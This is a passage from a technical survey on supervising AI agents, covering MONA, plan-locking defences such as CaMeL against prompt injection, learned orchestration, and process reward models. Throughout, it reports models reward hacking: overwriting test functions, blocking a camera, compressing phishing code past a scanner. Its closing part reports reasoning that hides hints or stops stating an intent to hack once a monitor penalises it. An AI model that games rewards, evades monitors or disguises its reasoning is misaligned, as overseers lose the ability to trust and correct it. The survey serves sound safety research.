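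The planner would still have an incentive to influence the copy. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues rewarded the first step according to how well a fixed model did on the second. Training slanted the first step's wording, and the fixed model responded to the slant even though it hadn't been trained to. The forbidden information affected decisions again, although the optimisation was still myopic.

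Training had again tied the first step's reward to what happened afterwards. Approval protects against multi-step hacks only when it reflects whether an action makes sense to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues arrange the possible sources of approval roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Source of the approval score | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task from this point | Rules out plans that the overseer could not carry out |
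| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the system | Rules out plans whose value the overseer cannot see |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | The forecaster may foresee that a hack will score well and not mention it |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The action may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The AI system finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
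| The AI system finishes the real task | Equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

Their main experiments used the overseer's prediction of usefulness. They expect this to be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is usually easier than making and carrying out a better one. But they only argued for this ordering and left it to others to test in realistic settings.

### Replacing perfect approval with a learned model

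The toy world's perfect approval came from a calculation that assumed the designers already knew the right behaviour. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) replaced it with approval that a program learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated the chance that an action belonged to intended behaviour, and another estimated the chance that it belonged to a hack. The agent's reward was the difference between the two estimates.

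| Training | Runs with the hack | Runs with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and perfect approval come from the original researchers' released data. Heath reran a simpler version of the experiment but not the full neural-network training, so these two rows are not independent confirmation.

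Training with learned approval prevented the hack, but the agent lost most of its ability to do the task. It could barely push a box into a hole, so it had little chance to block the camera first. The best run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had a single run. As Heath acknowledges, the learned approval may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour, and longer training could bring back either the missing ability or the hack.

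The classifiers also needed examples labelled as hacks, but MONA is most useful when nobody can recognise the hack and so nobody could supply those labels.

### Hacks that fit in one step

MONA doesn't discourage hacks that take only one step. In the test-writing experiment, the model could have written code that recognised each test's input and returned the expected output. The length penalty, rather than MONA, discouraged this. If hard-coding ten tests took 500 characters, the model would have lost a full point, as much as it could earn by passing every test.

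Ordinary training on coding problems can produce this kind of hack quickly. In *Steering RL Training*, researchers rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for solving programming problems in a setting where it could also overwrite the function that tested its answer. The model learned to overwrite the function in every run within about 80 to 100 training steps, and did so 79% of the time in the evaluation. Since the model can write the answer and replace the test in the same response, cutting off rewards from later responses would change nothing.

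Single-step hacks should at least be easier to catch, because the overseer has less to look through. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that gives coding agents opportunities to cheat, partly supports this. Codex and Claude Code sometimes cheated openly, for instance by writing expected answers into the code or editing the test files. A language model judge detected the unambiguous cases very well, and hidden tests added little to its detection. Cases are harder when reasonable people would disagree about whether the code is a hack.

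Developers can move the boundary by choosing how much a step contains. If the whole drug review counts as one step, MONA is the same as training on the final grade. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately, but small enough that no single step could do unacceptable harm. For very capable systems, the steps might have to be very short.

One example in the MONA paper depends on how the agent's work is divided into steps. An agent trained to earn money starts sending phishing emails with malicious code, and a scanner on outgoing code catches it. If ordinary reinforcement learning then penalises the agent for each alarm, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gains nothing from compressing the code, because the overseer sees no use in it. This works only if compressing and sending are separate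 steps. If one step covers both, compressing the code avoids that step's penalty, so the agent has a reason to learn it.

### Persuading the overseer

Training on approval also rewards a model for being persuasive. Farquhar and colleagues allow the model to explain an action before the overseer scores it, but warn that this makes single-step hacking more likely. For example, a doctor who reads that duplicate reports are "already handled by the database" may give a high score without checking. The experiments on plan review suggest that people miss many faults even when no one has trained a model to get plans past them.

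Steven Byrnes raises the same concern in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA* (2023), a critique of a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who got the idea mainly from Christiano. MONA, which Byrnes later added to the title, is another name for the idea. In Karnofsky's version, the AI system thinks without access to the outside world and then proposes a step. Auditors judge a small sample of these proposals before anyone carries them out, and their verdict trains only the thinking since the previous step.

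Byrnes objects to calling this kind of training process-based. A system could think for five hours in a way nobody can follow and then propose a single email. The auditors would see only the email, which is the outcome of a hidden process. Plan approval has the same limit, since a readable plan doesn't reveal how the model arrived at it.

Byrnes argues that the training would teach the system to write proposals that look better than they are. Its explanations might grow more elaborate and turn into disinformation wherever the auditors can't check them. Karnofsky replies that exaggerating a proposal's merits is not the sort of habit that leads an AI system to escape human control. Byrnes accepts this, and agrees that the method would stop training from reinforcing small, unnoticed grabs for power. That may be enough to prevent a catastrophe, but a doctor could still get a wrong answer from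 a persuasive plan that counts every trial four times.

Byrnes and Karnofsky disagree more about *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but causes unwanted behaviour in new situations. Auditors care about what a proposal will lead to, so a system has to predict those consequences to predict approval. Byrnes thinks it would probably come to want some of them for their own sake. During training, such wants would usually help it earn approval, so training would strengthen them. In an unfamiliar situation they could conflict with what the auditors want, and a capable system might act before anyone could correct it. Karnofsky considers this noticeably less likely than trouble from directly rewarding unintended outcomes. Neither has an experiment that settles the question, and MONA's theorem doesn't cover goals acquired this way.

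### What the overseer cannot foresee

Byrnes's stronger objection is that a system trained like this may not accomplish much. In 2016, AlphaGo, a Go program trained partly by playing against itself, made a move, now known as move 37, that top players first thought was a blunder. Training on human experts' approval would have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In Go, that restriction only does harm, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is flawed, an overseer can't tell whether a baffling action is brilliant or a hack, and using MONA means forgoing the brilliant actions to avoid the hacks.

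An auditor who hasn't followed the project may also be unable to see much of what makes ordinary work useful. In one of Byrnes's examples, a system designing an aeroplane proposes to email a supplier and ask at what temperature its factory tempers the steel for its bolts. This could be the right question, but the auditor would have to understand the design so far and a good deal of metallurgy to know that. The auditor would also have to prefer this proposal to perhaps a million others that look just as sensible, because the system itself has no goal of getting the aeroplane built.

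Requests for information are especially hard to judge. Suppose a system designing a laser sensor asks to buy a $225 safety standard because it is unsure how to calculate a limit. The auditor can judge whether a person would be unsure, but can't see whether the system could already calculate it. Training then favours requests that seem likely to resolve the system's uncertainty, even if they would not.

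Farquhar and colleagues partly answer this. Approval happens in training, so it can take far longer than a check during a real run, and an overseer could commission a research team to judge one difficult step. Byrnes had anticipated expensive audits and doubts that they would be practical if each came close to redoing the project. Smaller steps make harm easier to spot but don't solve this problem, because judging a small step's usefulness often requires more context from the rest of the project.

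The experiments suggest that Byrnes asks too much of the auditor in at least some cases. The grader in the test-writing task couldn't tell ten varied tests from ten copies of one test, yet MONA still produced better code than ordinary training. The model already knew a lot about writing tests, so it didn't have to learn the whole skill from approval. Byrnes was mainly concerned with future systems that learn most of their abilities through reinforcement learning, and says the critique may not carry over to language models. The task also had only two short steps, and the grader didn't need to know any history. None of these experiments tests MONA on a project like the aeroplane, where the model would have to build up context over weeks.

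For current systems, Farquhar and colleagues recommend improving monitoring before trying MONA, unless a developer can't tolerate even rare, disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

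## What does locking a plan before execution guarantee?

A system can let a model write a plan, freeze the plan, and then have software permit only the planned actions. In an engineered workflow, the program that calls the steps enforces their order, and it could do the same for steps that a model had written. A doctor's approval of a plan does not force the model to carry it out, and neither does training on that approval.

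Security researchers developed this approach because agents read web pages, emails and other material written by strangers. Such material may contain a prompt injection, which is text worded as an instruction, and a model that picks its next action after reading it may follow it. If the model finishes planning before it reads any such material, the injection cannot change the plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends planning in a trusted state, then executing "with the plan held immutable".

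### From a list of actions to a program

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls the basic version *plan-then-execute*. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Before opening the calendar, the model commits to reading today's entries and sending an email to the boss's address. The calendar entries then can't make the assistant take any other action, but they can still change what the email says, because the assistant writes the body after reading them.

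The guarantee depends on how much the plan specifies. An assistant that commits only to using "find" and "move" commands can still move the wrong files to the wrong place. Locking the plan also gives no protection if the user has pasted untrusted text into the request.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the list of actions with a program. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), a *privileged model* reads the user's request and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. This model never sees what the tools return. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an email address, it calls a *quarantined model*, which can read the text but has no tools. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools and stores the results as variables.

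The interpreter also labels each value with its source and who may read it, and tracks which values depend on which. Before each tool call, rules written as code check these labels and allow or refuse the call. For example, a rule might stop the program from emailing anything derived from private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

For the blood-pressure review, the privileged model would write a program that screens the papers, links reports of the same trial, has the quarantined model extract each result, and pools the results in code. It would write the program from the doctor's question, without reading any of the papers.

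### Control-flow integrity

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines precisely what CaMeL guarantees. A *control-flow plan* is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools to call and in what order, given the values that earlier calls return. An agent has *control-flow integrity* if its execution always stays within a control-flow plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

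Let *u* be the request, *e* the tool descriptions, *o*₁, *o*₂, … the results of successive tool calls, and *M* the model. An ordinary agent chooses its action at step *t* as

*a*ₜ = *M*(*u*, *e*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁),

so any word in any earlier result can affect what it does. Under CaMeL, the privileged model writes a program π = *M*(*u*, *e*), and from then on

*a*ₜ = π(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁).

The results still appear in the second formula because the program can contain "if" statements and can pass one tool's output to another. But the results can only select among the branches that π already contains. This holds no matter how easily the privileged model can be fooled, since it never receives the results.

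Suppose one of the 40 papers contains a sentence telling AI readers that the trial needs no risk-of-bias rating. An agent that chooses its own steps might skip the rating, but the interpreter still requests it. No sentence in a paper can add a web search or an email to the program, either.

The quarantined model still reads that paper, though, and a misleading sentence can make it return a wrong number. In the earlier example of ten equal trials, a pooled fall of 2 mmHg was too uncertain to show that the drug works. If the model overstates the fall in one trial by 10 mmHg, the pooled fall becomes 3 mmHg, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 5.9 mmHg. The conclusion changes from "unclear" to "the drug works", even though every planned step runs in the right order. The label on the number would help a statistician trace it to the paper but wouldn't show that it was wrong.

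Engineers can contain such errors by giving each paper its own call to a quarantined model, so that text in one paper affects only that paper's numbers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest combining the outputs with an operation whose result one bad value can't shift far. A median would qualify, but the usual weighted average wouldn't.

In the earlier bound on the probability of failure, locking the plan reduces only *h*, the chance of a departure from the plan. It removes departures in the choice and order of tool calls, but it doesn't correct errors in the plan itself, so a program that counts every trial four times will still do so after it is locked.

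The guarantee also depends on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the use of Python, because features such as exceptions make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a language designed for security. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes such a language, with machine-checked proofs about the interpreter that calls the model. The guarantee applies to every agent written in the language, but it doesn't cover what someone could infer from whether a run finishes.

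Using several agents can break the guarantee even if CaMeL protects each one. If an orchestrator includes a tool's output in its message to another agent, the second agent treats the whole message as its user's request and plans from it. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a hierarchy of two or more such agents lacks control-flow integrity if any tool returns untrusted data. To prevent this, they send instructions and data separately and have the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

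### Checking every branch before the run

Because a locked plan is a program, software can check every path through it before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues added this to CaMeL. Their system converts the program into a finite set of states and the transitions between them, then checks it against rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over the course of a run. For the drug review, one rule might be

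A[¬pool U link],

which means that on every path the program links duplicate reports at some point and doesn't pool any results before then. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the model uses it to repair the plan.

To keep the number of states finite, the checker assumes a loop could stop or continue after any pass, so it sometimes rejects a sound plan. Like the simpler plan verifiers, it enforces only the rules someone has written.

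### How many tasks can a locked plan solve?

CaMeL usually solves fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the difference on 112 professional tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator delegates work to four specialised agents. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered the share of tasks solved by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They first had to document the format of every tool's output, because a model that can't see a result needs its format in advance to plan how to process it.

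*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL solved only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that covers work such as handling email and making payments. SecureClaw, a rival defence that lets the model choose each step as it goes, solved 59. SecureClaw's developers ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have lowered its score.

In one experiment, locking the plan was associated with a higher success rate. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Baya, which writes a Python program for a task and tests it on simulated responses before contacting the website. Averaged over three models, Baya solved 77.8% of 581 web tasks, while an agent with the same interfaces that chose one action at a time solved 66.7%.

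Baya cost about twice as much per task and took 3.8 times as long, so the extra computation may explain part of its lead. The lead was only 2.4 points with GPT-5.6 Luna. Chow and colleagues also hand-built a documented interface for each website, with functions that the site's own programming interface lacked.

The form of the plan also affected the success rate. An earlier version of Baya wrote each plan as a structured list of calls, with their order and dependencies, for a fixed program to carry out. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, writing plans in full Python instead raised the average success rate across the four websites from 66.9% to 82.4%. Tasks that involved sorting results or searching through many pages gained the most.

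### When the next step depends on what the agent finds

Chow and colleagues distinguish tasks by how much they depend on what the agent reads. Buying the highest-rated headphones under $200 needs only a program. Summarising product reviews needs a model to read them, but the actions are known in advance. If the request is to do whatever the boss's latest email says, the plan can't be locked beforehand, because the actions depend on the email. An earlier analysis they cite found no tasks like this in WebArena, the benchmark they took their tasks from, so their results don't show what an agent would lose by locking its plan in such cases.

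The drug review is mostly like summarising reviews, but a model that must plan before reading the papers can't add a step if one of them reports a crossover trial. The model could instead write a branch for each likely trial design, let the quarantined model choose among them, and refer any other design to the doctor.

A plan written in advance needs more branches when more could happen during the run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Its plans for computer tasks had 39.7 branches on average, with tests such as whether a cookie banner is visible, compared with 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of each plan went unused in any one run. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved while free to look at the screen, the version with a locked plan solved 31 on the first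 attempt and 62 within five attempts.

Adding branches to a plan also weakens the guarantee, because each branch is another course of action that untrusted data can select. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) points out that a plan loose enough to cover every possible situation would hardly restrict an agent.

The model can instead write a new plan when the old one fails, as Magentic-UI does before asking the user to approve again. But if the model reads the first *k* results before replanning, the new plan is *M*(*u*, *e*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₖ), and untrusted text in those results can shape it. A system that replans this way after every step is an ordinary agent. A person can review each new plan, but this again relies on reviewers who miss many faults.

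Labels on data can at least reduce how often a system has to ask a person for approval. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents that used labels and asked only about tool calls that broke a rule needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals than an agent without labels, and completed the same share of tasks.

Another option is to hide the results from the model that replans. Fides, which Foerster and colleagues also tested, asks the planner for one action at a time but hides what the tools returned. It solved about as many computer tasks as their version of CaMeL, but used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for a single plan.

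Kaer, the system that Mallick and colleagues built, reports a failed step to the planner only as one of 13 fixed conditions, such as a missing value or an exhausted time limit. The planner can then revise the unfinished steps using seven operations, such as inserting a step or giving one to another agent. Software checks the revised plan against the permissions the user set at the start, and the user must authorise anything beyond them. The task ends after a fixed number of failures.

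Mallick and colleagues compared four arrangements on 14 tasks designed to need replanning, using GPT-5.6 Sol:

| What guides the new plan | Tasks solved | Attempts to misdirect the system that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the agents write | 91.4% | 35.0% |
| Everything the agents write, within limits set before the run | 54.3% | 69.8% |
| Failure reports in ordinary language | 74.3% | 75.7% |
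| Fixed failure conditions only (Kaer) | 64.3% | 92.3% |

Most of the tasks that Kaer couldn't solve depended on a detail that the fixed conditions leave out, such as where to find missing data. In the drug review, the planner could learn that a paper lacks a standard deviation and add a step to look for it, but it had no access to the footnote in the paper that gives the address of the full dataset.

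Kaer also replans only when a step reports a failure. In a task about customer complaints, the original plan left out one of the places where complaints were stored. Every step reported success, so Kaer never revised the plan.

### A plan in the prompt is only advice

Many systems only put the plan in the model's instructions. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) call such a plan "only advisory and without enforcement". They studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, the code repair agent, with four older models. SWE-agent's standard instructions tell the model to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, write a patch and validate it.

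The models departed from this plan in different ways. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug, especially on easier problems. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 often tried to reproduce the bug before looking for the relevant code. Devstral-small followed the plan's order but added steps, such as running the project's existing tests.

Liu and colleagues scored each run on three fractions: how many of the planned phases occurred, how many first occurred in the right order, and how far the run kept to planned phases. The overall score is the cube root of their product. With a four-phase plan, a run that finds the code, patches it and stops gets 2/4, 2/4 and 1, which gives an overall score of 0.63. A program that called the four phases in order would always score 1.

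Repeating the plan every five steps raised success rates for all four models, which suggests that the plan had less effect on their actions as the run grew longer. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) examines a stronger remedy, in which the model declares its approach to a task and ordinary software passes the task to a program built for that approach.

An error in a plan's structure can do more harm when the plan is locked than when the model is free to leave it. In the study by Liu and colleagues, instructions that left out an important phase generally led to worse results than having no plan. Models sometimes limited the damage by ignoring a poor instruction. For example, when told to write the patch before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small often reproduced the bug first anyway. Software that enforced the order would have prevented it from doing so.

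## What can be checked when a system learns its own structure?

When training or an automated search produces a task's structure, nobody approves a plan beforehand, so what a reviewer can check depends on the record the system leaves. Some searches produce a program, which engineers can read before they use it. A model trained to delegate leaves a log of the subtasks it gave to other models. A model that divides up the blood-pressure review in its own reasoning leaves only the text of that reasoning, which may not match how it reached the answer.

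### Programs found by search

Hu, Lu and Clune described an early search of this kind in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024). A language model receives an archive of agents, written as code, with their scores, and writes a new agent. Software tests the new agent on a set of validation questions and adds it to the archive with its score, and the process repeats. On a reading-comprehension benchmark, the search found an agent that scored 13.6 points higher than hand-designed ones.

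AFlow, which Zhang, Xiang and colleagues introduced later the same year, searches more systematically:

1. It starts from a workflow that is little more than a single call to a model, and scores it on the validation questions.
2. It picks one of the workflows tried so far, favouring high scores but leaving the others some chance.
3. A language model reads that workflow and a record of which earlier changes helped, then writes one modification. It might reword a prompt or add a step that reviews the answer.
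4. AFlow runs the new workflow on the validation questions several times and averages the scores.
5. It records whether the change helped and picks another workflow to modify, until the best scores stop improving or it runs out of rounds.

Across six benchmarks, the resulting workflows beat hand-designed methods by 5.7% on average.

Reviewers can inspect the winning program as they would one written by an engineer. They can read which steps it contains and what each one receives, and a plan verifier can check it against written rules. In the drug review, reviewers would see at once whether any step links duplicate reports. But while engineers can usually explain why they included a step, a step found by search is there only because workflows containing it scored well, possibly by luck.

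Luck also inflates the score of the workflow that a search selects. Suppose a search tries 20 workflows on 100 validation questions, and each workflow has a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points. If the workflows' errors are unrelated, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 79% on average. Repeating the runs, as AFlow does, averages out the model's randomness but not the luck of which questions are in the set.

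A fresh set of questions gives a fairer estimate, but it can't reveal a fault that no question in either set triggers. If no question involved two reports of the same trial, a workflow without a step to link them would score as well as one with it. A search that also penalised running costs would favour leaving the step out.

*DynaFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the search with training. Its main model writes a new JavaScript program for each question. The program creates helper models, gives each one instructions and passes results between them. The main model then reads the outputs and the trace, and can write another program if needed. On one competition problem about counting palindromes, the model before training gave the whole problem to one helper, which made an arithmetic error. After training, it had three helpers use different methods and a fourth compare their results,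 and all four reached the right answer.

A program can lead to a correct answer and still be faulty. For their training data, Li and colleagues collected 2,257 programs that a stronger model had written and that had led to correct answers. A judge model then read each question and program, without seeing the answer or the results of the run, and looked for three kinds of fault. A program might present an unsupported claim to its helpers as a fact, steer a checker towards an expected answer, or fail to pass on information that a later step needed. The judge rejected more than two thirds of the programs as faulty or incomplete, leaving 712, although a score based on final answers would have rewarded all of them.

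Further training on the 712 programs raised the model's accuracy on 688 questions from 85.5% to 88.1% when it had to use a workflow. Some of this gain may have come from the extra training rather than the better examples. Li and colleagues note that separating the two would require a comparison with an equally large random selection, but they don't report one. They also found fewer faults in the model's programs after this training, but the judge model that graded the programs had also selected the training data.

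DynaFlow beat AFlow by 11.6 points overall, mostly because it could search the web. Without the 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that calls for looking up facts, DynaFlow scored 90.0% and AFlow 88.5%. AFlow was also reusing workflows it had found for other datasets, so a new workflow search might have closed the gap.

### An orchestrator that learned to delegate

Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 to decide for itself when to create helpers. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an orchestrator with two extra tools. One creates a helper with a name and a written role, and the other gives a helper a task. Several helpers can work at once, and each sends back a single message when it finishes. Because creating a helper is a tool call, like running a web search, training can make it more or less likely.

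Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The helpers were fixed, earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treated their messages like any other tool output. If both had been learning, it would have been hard to tell during training whether a poor result came from how the task was divided or from poor work on one part.

The orchestrator's reward had three terms:

reward = λ₁ × (helpers created) + λ₂ × (subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result).

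Moonshot added the term for creating helpers because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do everything itself, a failure Moonshot calls *serial collapse*. But this term invites reward hacking, since the orchestrator can create many helpers without dividing the task usefully. The term for finished subtasks is meant to prevent that. Moonshot lowered λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only the final result counted.

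None of these reward terms measures whether the task was divided well. A helper can finish a pointless subtask, and a faulty structure can still produce a good final result, as happened in many of DynaFlow's examples. Lowering λ₁ to zero removes the reward for creating helpers, but the model may keep creating them.

Moonshot created training tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources, but did not tell the model to divide them. It measured the length of a run in *critical steps*. A run consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator acts and may start a group of helpers. Only the slowest helper in a group counts:

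critical steps = the sum, over all stages, of (the orchestrator's steps + the slowest helper's steps).

Suppose reading one of the 40 blood-pressure papers takes three steps. A single agent needs 120 steps. If an orchestrator spends one step dividing the papers equally among four helpers, the count is 1 + 30 = 31. If it gives one helper 25 papers and the other three five each, the count is 1 + 75 = 76. With 40 helpers, one for each paper, the count is 1 + 3 = 4.

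The measure therefore rewards even divisions, but it rewards using 40 helpers most, and none of those helpers could notice that two papers report the same trial. A later stage could compare the papers, but it would add to the count. The orchestrator would learn to include this stage only if some training tasks contained duplicates and missing them lowered the grade for the final result.

| Test | Single agent | Swarm of helpers |
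|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web-research questions) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| BrowseComp, with the single agent allowed to clear its history | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts into a table) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's in-house test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On BrowseComp, the swarm's lead over the single agent shrinks from 17.8 points to 3.5 if the single agent can clear its history when its memory fills up. Each helper could take up to 100 steps, so the swarm may have used far more computation. Moonshot didn't compare the swarm with an untrained orchestrator that had the same helpers, so the scores don't show how much the model gained by learning to divide tasks.

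The swarm reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent. *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot AI's announcement of the model, also reports that running time fell by 80% in internal tests, and gives limits of 100 helpers and 1,500 tool calls per task.

### What the log of a swarm shows

In one example from the technical report, a user supplied 32 recordings of a video game, 24 hours in all, and asked for a web page with a timeline of events. A person reading the trace afterwards can see that the orchestrator listed the files and created 32 helpers, one for each recording. It gave each helper instructions that specified which file to analyse and where to save the analysis. After the helpers reported back, the orchestrator read all 32 analyses, created nine more helpers to cut video clips, and built the page.

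From this log, a reviewer or a simple program could confirm that every recording went to exactly one helper. The orchestrator's reasoning, also in the log, refers to a file with instructions to use parallel helpers for large videos. Written instructions, as well as training, therefore shaped the structure in this example.

The orchestrator receives only each helper's closing message. If a helper skims half a recording and reports success, the orchestrator may have no sign that anything is wrong. A reviewer has to open that helper's trace to find the problem.

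*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides the orchestrator's job into five decisions that such logs can help people audit: when to create a helper, whom to give a task to, what to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Among 84 works collected up to May 2026, Zhang found no method that explicitly trained the decision to stop. That decision is also hard to audit, because stopping too early leaves entries missing from the log rather than a faulty entry that an auditor could find.

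Researchers can also use logs to grade the parts of an orchestrator's job separately. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks, giving each the same pool of helpers. A judge model rated how well each orchestrator divided the tasks, assigned them and combined the results. The orchestrators were consistently weakest at combining the results.

Kimi K2.5 ran the most helpers at once in these tests but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. On tasks drawn from WideSearch, Kimi K2.5 had the second-lowest score of the ten models. These results would fit a model that had learned to create helpers partly because training rewarded it, but Gao and colleagues did not test that explanation. They also did not let the orchestrator use tools itself, and its helpers were other companies'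 models. An orchestrator that learned to work with one set of helpers may do worse with another.

Moonshot has since enlarged the system. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* lists limits of 300 helpers and more than 4,000 tool calls for Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, and says the swarm now runs on Kimi K3. *Kimi K3*, the company's July announcement of that model, doesn't explain how Moonshot trained the swarm, but it warns of "excessive proactiveness", meaning that the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when a request is ambiguous. Moonshot advises developers who need firm boundaries to put them in the model's instructions, but a model can depart from its instructions, as the SWE-agent runs showed.

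### Scoring steps that the model chose

When one model works through a problem alone, its structure appears, if anywhere, in the reasoning it writes before answering. A *process reward model* scores each step of that reasoning. Uesato and colleagues trained one for their word problems in 2022. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps, from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, as correct, incorrect or neutral, stopping at the first mistake in each solution.

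The process reward model learns to estimate the probability that each step is correct, and scores a solution by multiplying these probabilities. A solution whose three steps have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40 scores 0.37, and a reader can tell from the 0.40 that the last step is the one to check.

Lightman and colleagues had a language model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. A reward model trained with process supervision scored the solutions, and the one it scored highest was correct for 78.2% of the problems. The figure was 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers, and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison is inexact, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

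The model in these experiments chose how many steps to write and what to put in each. Nobody approved this division of the problem beforehand, and people judged the steps after the model had written them. They could detect a missing step only if its absence made a later step wrong. In the drug review, a labeller would have reason to mark "pool the 40 trials" as incorrect only if they knew about duplicate reports.

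Multiplying the probabilities can also affect how a model divides its work. Ten steps with a probability of 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, while thirty such steps give 0.55. A model trained to raise this score could do so by writing fewer, larger steps, even if people found them harder to check.

Later researchers generated step labels automatically. In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues had a model continue a solution several times from each step, and labelled the step by whether those continuations reached the known answer. This requires no human judgement of the steps, but it measures the chance of reaching the known answer from a step rather than whether the step is correct. Suppose the label is the share of continuations that succeed. If a step contains a slip, but six of eight continuations correct it and reach the answer, the faulty step gets 0.75. A correct step at the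 start of a difficult method might get less.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on these automatic labels were worse at locating errors than models trained on labels from people or from a judge model. Results improved when the researchers kept only examples on which the continuations and the judge agreed. Automatic labels apply outcome supervision to individual steps, so a step can get credit for what happens after it. The simulated outcomes that Farquhar and colleagues warned against using as approval have the same weakness.

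DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1, but gave them up. According to its 2025 report, steps in general reasoning are hard to define, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and a model in training can easily exploit a learned reward model. DeepSeek instead trained an early version of R1 with rewards for correct final answers and for following a simple output format. That version learned to check and reconsider its own work without being shown how.

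### Does the written reasoning show the structure in use?

Scoring a model's written steps reveals little about its structure if it reached its answer some other way. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings that contained a loophole, which the models learned to use almost every time. In most of these settings, they mentioned the loophole in less than 2% of cases.

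A model can easily leave a hint out of its reasoning because following the hint requires no working out, but hiding something that takes several steps to work out is harder. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the target behaviour too difficult for a model to carry out without writing out its reasoning. Models then had trouble hiding the behaviour from a monitor unless they received substantial help.

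In the drug review, a model that pools 40 results will probably have to write the numbers down or pass them to a tool, where a reviewer can check them. But it might treat each paper as a separate trial without mentioning it, because doing so requires no calculation.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor a coding agent for reward hacking. The monitor caught 95% of certain hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. The researchers then trained the agent with a penalty for reasoning that the monitor flagged. With enough of this training, the agent kept hacking but stopped stating its intention to hack.

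This result complicates process supervision of reasoning, because rewarding a model for good-looking steps may produce either better steps or a less truthful account of what the model is doing. Developers can reduce this risk by using the monitor only to detect problems and not to train the model, but then they can't correct the reasoning directly.

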